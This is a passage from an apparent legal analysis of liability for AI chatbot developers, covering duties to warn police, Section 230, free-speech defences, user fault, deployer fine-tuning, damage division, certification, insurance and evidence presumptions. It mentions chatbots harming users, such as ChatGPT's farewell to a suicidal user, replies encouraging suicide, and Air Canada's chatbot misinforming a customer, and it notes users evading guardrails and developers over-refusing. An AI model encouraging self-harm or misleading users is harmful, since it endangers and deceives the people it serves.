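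Reporting users to the police also reduces their privacy. Someone who fears a police visit may stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, and may have nobody else to tell. Therapists raised the same objection to *Tarasoff*. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides in American states by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Other differences between the states may have affected his estimate, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that these duties increase homicides. Privacy law may be a smaller barrier to warnings than OpenAI suggested in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT.

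The most awkward objection is that companies have a reason not to review accounts if doing so triggers a duty. OpenAI would be in a better position in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits if nobody had reviewed the account, which is a bad lesson for its competitors. Ramakrishnan's worry about testing applies even more simply here, because a company can avoid such knowledge just by dismissing its reviewers. A rule that covered only what employees had read would therefore need a second rule requiring a reasonable system of review. That system should focus on the gravest threats so that it does not become general surveillance.

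Entrustment is easier to justify than warning. Closing an account, or declining to restore one, discloses nothing to third parties, and the company can reverse a mistake within a day. A wrongly accused user loses a useful service but does not face a police visit. However, closure may achieve very little, as Van Rootselaar's second account showed, and a user determined to hurt somebody can also switch to another model.

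A sensible compromise would require a host to review an account promptly when an identifiable victim reports it, and to restrict the account if the report holds up. The host would have to alert the police only when a trained reviewer has concluded, or plainly should have concluded, that a user has made a serious threat of physical violence against an identifiable person or place. The law could protect reviewers who make reasonable decisions in good faith, whether or not they report, so that neither choice is automatically safer. Under this rule, Doe would have a strong argument about the months after her letter. The Tumbler Ridge families would have one if the logs contain a threat against the school and the reviewers did recommend calling the police. Adams's estate would have to base its claim on the model's design, since no one alleges that anyone at OpenAI knew she was in danger.

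## Defences and the division of damages

A plaintiff who proves carelessness and causation may still lose if the developer has a defence. Federal immunity for websites or the constitutional protection of speech can defeat the whole claim, while a user's own fault often only reduces the damages the developer pays.

### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, largely so that websites would not be liable for what their users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the writer but not Meta. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, to be immune a defendant must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information comes from "another information content provider".

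A hosted model is plainly an online service, so the main dispute is over who provided the answer. A developer can argue that its model only remixes other people's writing from its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that people value generative AI because it creates new text, and that a chatbot that only copied other websites would add little to a search engine. This reply is convincing, since nobody else had written the farewell that ChatGPT sent to Zane Shamblin. In a non-binding remark at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that Section 230 immunity would not cover AI chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

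Two decisions about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook come closer to settling the matter. The law professor Eric Goldman describes both in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Judge Richard Seeborg, who also has the federal Soelberg case, issued them on the same day in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and some of the images. Seeborg refused immunity at that stage because the new wording was "still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers had supplied the idea. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements, and he dismissed the case.

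If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer whose model writes a fraudulent email would have no immunity, but the service that delivers the email would. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word might also be immune for that passage. The ruling is only a trial judge's view of unproven allegations. However, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, also finds that courts are more reluctant to grant the immunity early in cases about generative AI. Blavin represented Character Technologies, so he had no incentive to exaggerate the trend.

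The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost. In June Seeborg accepted Meta's argument that if it had helped write the advertisements, the case was about its own false statements to investors, and a federal statute bars state-law suits over such statements. A pensioner who gave her bank details to a fraudster would not face that obstacle, because she bought no shares.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through awards of damages. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies compared its chatbot to the Ozzy Osbourne song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, which families had also blamed for suicides. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, according to Courthouse News.

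In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted part of this defence. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users have a right to receive speech, and she let the company assert that right on their behalf. She relied on earlier cases in which a beer seller defended the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer, and a lecturer defended the rights of unmarried people who wanted contraceptives.

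But the company also had to show that the output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it was. She thought the company had likened chatbots to other media, such as video games, without explaining the resemblance. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. When people write an algorithm to remove posts that express a certain view, it carries out their choice, but if they let a language model decide what counts as hateful, it is less clear that any person has made an expressive choice. Conway considered Character.AI's output closer to the second case.

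The free-speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that losing First Amendment protection would have profound consequences, because people use AI to communicate and to find information. FIRE also argues that the ruling breaks with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technology. It has a point, because if a chatbot's output were never speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it. Conway did not rule that it is never speech, and the settlement left the question open.

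A Georgia state court had taken a different approach two days earlier in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued over false statements ChatGPT had made about him. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because it found no "actual malice", a standard meant to protect free speech. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts this ruling with Conway's scepticism.

A developer may still be liable even if the output is speech. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim over Osbourne's music by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself. But the Supreme Court of California had refused to let the radio station in *Weirum* use free speech as a defence to liability for a death its contest had caused. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeal court went further and let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers,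 although the publisher had conceded for the purposes of argument that it meant to help criminals. Osbourne sang the same words to everyone, whereas a chatbot answers one person and can respond to what that person has just said. A reply that encourages a particular suicidal user to act is therefore closer to *Weirum* than to *McCollum*.

Plaintiffs can also avoid some of the constitutional argument by challenging a chatbot's design rather than its words. As in the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, this is easier for age checks and account suspension than for refusal training and output filters, because a jury can't decide that a model should have refused without judging what it said. Courts will probably have to address the constitutional argument in cases about missing filters, and a statute that classifies chatbots as products would not remove it.

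The suit over the Florida State shooting involves both kinds of guardrail. According to Law360, OpenAI has raised free speech as a defence, and Joshi, the widow who is suing, replies that the First Amendment cannot protect the company's conduct. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously come from someone planning murder. If that is right, a rule against such answers would also withhold them from journalists and worried students.

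But PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that Joshi also says OpenAI should have built in a way to tell someone that the police might need to investigate. The free-speech defence is weaker against that claim because ChatGPT could have given the same answers while a reviewer read the conversation. However, a duty to report raises problems of privacy and false alarms. The court does not appear to have ruled on the defence by 6 December 2026.

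The two federal defences conflict, because a developer invoking Section 230 argues that somebody else provided the words, while claiming a speaker's rights means arguing that the words are its own. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* warns that a company can lose both protections, depending on its role in the output. A developer can partly avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

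### Terms of use, warnings and the user's fault

Developers' terms of use normally forbid illegal and harmful uses, so a developer can argue in its defence that the user broke them. This defence is weak against third parties, such as a pensioner who receives a fraudulent email, because they never agreed to the terms. Banning fraud in the terms also makes it hard for the developer to argue that fraud was unforeseeable.

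Terms of service matter more when the user is the person harmed, but courts are reluctant to let a company use a standard form to escape liability for physical injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign before treatment, because people need such services and cannot bargain over the terms. It is debatable whether chatbots are important enough for the same rule to apply. A child can escape the terms more easily, since California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

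Users cannot rely much on the terms of service either. The *Bouck* plaintiffs argued that Meta's ban on fraudulent advertisements was a promise to keep such advertisements off Facebook. Judge Seeborg read the ban as a duty on users, not a commitment by Meta. A user who sues a developer for failing to enforce its own rules will therefore probably need to rely on negligence or consumer-protection law rather than contract.

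Warnings can be a stronger defence. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia court in *Walters* found that no reasonable person would have read ChatGPT's output as fact after seeing its disclaimers. The court also treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers as evidence of care, which gives developers a reason to document such work. But a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes does not protect against an accurate answer about suicide methods. Under the Restatement, a warning also does not replace a safer design where one is reasonably available.

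A claim over a missing warning can succeed only if someone would have read the warning. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a plaintiff who ignored a product's warnings cannot argue that their inadequacy caused the injury. Character Technologies argued that Garcia should have to show that she habitually read warnings. Conway disagreed and, for the time being, accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

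The user's own fault usually reduces damages instead of ending the claim. Suppose a jury values a family's losses at $5 million and finds a teenager 60% at fault for his death. In California the family would receive $2 million. In Florida it would probably receive nothing, because the state has barred most negligence claims by people more than half at fault since 2023. The English judges in *Reeves* halved the damages to reflect the prisoner's part in his own death.

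Jurors should be careful when assigning percentages of fault if the missing guardrail was meant for people in crisis. A man who lies to a chatbot to get past its suicide filter has, in one sense, contributed to his death. But suicidal people predictably do this, and if jurors assign him 90% of the fault, the developer has little reason to protect the users who most need it.

### Blaming the software

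In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, was enacted by AB 316 and has applied since January 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant that had won by blaming the AI itself, though Air Canada had tried. Its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

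Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text meets most of that objection, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of other people or companies. OpenAI, for example, can still argue that a user evaded its guardrails or would have acted anyway. But it can't ask a jury to assign ChatGPT, say, 40% of the blame, which would leave that share of the damages unpaid.

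The rule does not determine which person is responsible. A federal appeal court held similarly in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, gains access to a computer under the federal hacking law. Techdirt's *Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law. But You Might* (2026) notes that the difficulty is identifying that person.

Companies may also say that only their software saw the warning signs. Meta made this argument in *Bouck*, pointing out that an automated system had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim "it had no idea what was going on". Goldman criticises him for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine's processing counts as knowledge, a question that is also unsettled in Joshi's case. If other judges adopted Seeborg's reasoning, it would help Joshi answer OpenAI's claim of ignorance.

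### Compliance with a rule or standard

American courts normally treat a developer's compliance with the law as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence, because most safety rules set a minimum. An operator with the crisis protocol required by SB 243 has complied with that statute, but a jury could still find that it should have passed suicidal users to a safer model.

Courts sometimes accept compliance with a regulation as a defence. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child fell ill after his mother, who read only Spanish, gave him aspirin that carried a warning in English. The Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer did not have to add a Spanish warning, because regulators had considered the matter and required only English. A developer could make the same argument if a regulator had considered a particular guardrail and decided not to require it. The argument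 would be weak under SB 53, because the developer writes the framework itself.

The EU's revised product directive has a narrow compliance defence, which applies when the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the campaign group offers to state legislatures, provides that compliance does not by itself defeat liability. That is a sensible default while the rules contain so little detail about particular guardrails. It would be harder to justify if a regulator had tested a model and specified every filter.

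### When a deployer changes the model

Responsibility is harder to place when a company other than the model's developer builds the product. Suppose a small firm makes a dieting app on a hosted model, and the app gives a dangerous diet plan to a girl with an eating disorder. The model's developer supplied a component, and the firm assembled the final product.

Under the component-parts rule that Conway applied, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the product and this made the product defective. She held that Google would not have been liable merely because Character.AI used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and supplied computing services that Character.AI could not have worked without, and this was enough to keep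 Google in the case. Conway also let a claim for aiding and abetting continue because Google, unlike Twitter in *Taamneh*, had allegedly tailored its services to one customer.

A developer that only sells API access has a good argument that it took no part in designing the dieting app. It may still be liable if the model was already defective when the firm that built the app started using it. What the firm did after that also affects whether the developer is liable.

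- **The firm switches off a guardrail.** If the developer lets approved clinics disable its eating-disorder filter and the firm lied to get approval, most of the fault is the firm's. If any customer can switch the filter off with one click, the developer should bear much more.
- **The firm fine-tunes the model.** Fine-tuning, or retraining a model on extra examples, can weaken refusals even if nobody intends it. The developer hosts the retrained model too, so it can run its safety tests again before the firm launches the app.
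- **The firm ignores a warning.** A developer can normally expect a competent business to read its instructions. That expectation stops being reasonable once the logs show that a product marked "adults only" is talking to schoolchildren all day.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had made a "substantial alteration". To qualify, the change must have altered the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and it must have caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, and the developer must prove that the exception applies. The exception would seldom apply to hosted models, because a developer that offers fine-tuning can foresee that some customers will weaken the guardrails.

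The EU directive similarly treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but only if it acts outside the original manufacturer's control. A change that the developer authorised counts as within its control. This probably covers fine-tuning through the developer's own API, but often would not cover retraining downloaded weights. These rules put more responsibility on a developer that hosts its model, which is fair because it has more power to prevent harm. They also add to the incentive to publish weights instead.

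A contract can change who ultimately pays the damages. In an indemnity clause, a deployer promises to reimburse the developer for claims over the deployer's product. An injured person who never signed the contract can still sue the developer. The deployer's promise may be worthless if it is a firm with six employees and cannot pay. If the deployer is a bank, the developer may recover everything and lose its financial reason to fix the model.

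The Future of Life Institute argues that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to deployers that cannot test the model, and its bill would void clauses that entitle a frontier developer to reimbursement. The objection is that a deployer is sometimes the better party to bear the risk, because it knows its customers and chose to remove the filter. Without such clauses, a developer may charge every deployer more or refuse to serve small ones. A narrower rule could let the deployer indemnify the developer for harm caused by the deployer's own changes, but not for harm caused by flaws in the original model.

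### Who pays when the user has no money

Suppose a criminal uses a deployer's product to injure someone, and the damages are $10 million. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the criminal, who has no money, 30% to the developer and 20% to the deployer.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The developer owes $3 million and the deployer $2 million, and the victim does not recover the user's $5 million share because the user cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which can then recover $2 million from the deployer but nothing from the user. Some American states instead divide the user's unpaid share between the parties that can pay, in proportion to their fault.

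| Invented example | Developer finally pays | Deployer finally pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Developer pays everything and recovers the deployer's 20% | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Developer and deployer split the user's share 3 to 2 | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Developer pays everything and the deployer is also insolvent | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

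California's usual rule for negligence combines the approaches. A defendant can owe all the economic damages, such as medical bills and lost income, but only its own share of damages for pain or grief. If $4 million of the $10 million were economic, the developer would owe up to $5.8 million, which is the full $4 million plus 30% of the other $6 million. The victim would receive $7 million in total.

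These rules affect which guardrails companies install. Suppose the developer could install a $4 million guardrail that would certainly prevent a $10 million injury. Under several liability, the developer would owe only $3 million in damages, so it would save money by leaving the guardrail out. If it expected to bear $8 million, it would install the guardrail. The deployer's incentives can differ. It would not spend $3 million on prevention to avoid paying $2 million, but it would if it also had to cover part of the user's share and pay $4 million in total.

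Several liability is fairer to a company that played a small part, and it keeps a developer from having to cover losses caused by everyone who builds on its model. Joint liability protects victims better, but a developer that may have to pay for its customers' mistakes will want to watch them closely and may turn away small firms and unusual uses. That is a real drawback, though a developer owes nothing in negligence unless it is at fault.

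There is a good case for joint liability when the guardrail's purpose was to stop the user. Under the Restatement, someone who fails to protect another person from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Otherwise, a careless company would pay less when the criminal's conduct was worse. Florida normally uses several liability, but in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman had shot a man in a shop's car park, its supreme court held that the jury could not reduce the defendants' share by assigning fault to the gunman. The legislature has since changed the rule for property owners. If the earlier rule still covers other defendants, Joshi could recover much more from OpenAI than a strict division of fault would allow.

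### Safe harbours for certified developers

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Fathom argues that juries are poorly suited to set the standard for AI, because they have no expertise and judge a developer's conduct years later. By the time of a verdict, the technology may have changed so much that other companies can learn little from it about reasonable care. Fathom proposes that experts keep the standards up to date and that independent verification organisations check whether developers meet them.

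How much certification protects developers matters as much as the quality of the standard they must meet. Ball's plan would block all misuse claims against certified developers. An earlier version of California's SB 813, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised in June 2025, would only have given them a presumption against liability that a plaintiff could rebut with evidence.

Even a rebuttable presumption can defeat a good claim if the developer holds the evidence. A certificate also describes a model as it was on the day of testing, and a hosted model may change the following week. And certification gives little information about individual users. A certifier could approve OpenAI's system for reviewing accounts without knowing that Doe would write to the company about her stalker.

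A workable safe harbour would cover only the risks the certifier tested. It would end if the developer hid results or materially changed the model, and it would not excuse a failure to act on a specific warning. Fathom itself accepts that courts must still be able to hear plaintiffs' claims and that judges must be able to revise the law. Within those limits, certification could reward honest testing, which ordinary liability may discourage.

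### Compulsory insurance and damage caps

Insurance addresses the problem of developers that cannot pay the damages they owe. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A guardrail that costs $50 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. It would prevent $80 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $16 million in expected damages, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

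If the law required insurance for the full $10 billion, and the premium matched the expected loss, the guardrail would cut the premium from $100 million to $20 million, and the developer would install it. This works only if the insurer can tell a good guardrail from a bad one. If the premium were the same either way, insurance would compensate victims but remove most of the developer's remaining reason to take care.

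The main objection is that insurers may be unable to set such a premium. They have long records of car crashes but no records of epidemics that began with a chatbot. One jailbreak could also affect every deployer of the same model at once, so insurers could not spread the risk over many separate accidents as they usually do. A legislature that required more cover than anyone would sell would in effect ban the model.

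American law on nuclear power offers a partial solution. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has combined compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. Reactor operators buy private cover, and after a serious accident they must all contribute to a shared fund. AI developers in a similar scheme would have reason to care about one another's guardrails. But there are few of them, so the fund might be small compared with the worst harms.

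A cap on damages makes insurance easier to sell because the insurer knows the most it can lose, but it also recreates the problem that insurance was meant to solve. With a $1 billion cap, the guardrail in the example would save the developer only $8 million a year, half of what it saved with no insurance. Caps on damages for pain and grief are also unfair. They would reduce the awards in many of the cases about chatbots and suicide, because a court can't easily calculate the lost earnings of a teenager who has died. A cap is easier to justify for a catastrophe, where it could be set high and combined with a public fund, than for injuries a developer can afford to pay for.

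### Presumptions about missing evidence

Some proposals make the case easier to prove without changing the damages. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep records of testing, monitoring and incidents for six years after release. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This would partly correct the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan, because a company gains less from keeping no records if their absence can be used as evidence against it.

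The bill's records include logs of the model's behaviour, which for a chatbot can contain millions of people's private conversations. Six years is a long time to keep conversations about subjects as sensitive as suicide in case of a lawsuit. The presumption should therefore apply fully to test results and release decisions, which concern the developer's own conduct. For conversations, the six-year duty could cover only accounts that a reviewer has flagged or a victim has reported, with a shorter retention limit for everything else.

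Courts should be more cautious about presuming causation. If a court assumed that every suicide after a long conversation with a chatbot was caused by the chatbot, developers would pay for many deaths they could not have prevented. They would probably respond by making their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide. The plaintiff should at least have to show that the missing guardrail was meant to prevent this kind of harm and that the developer's failure made proof of causation unavailable. The developer could then try to show that the guardrail would have made no difference.
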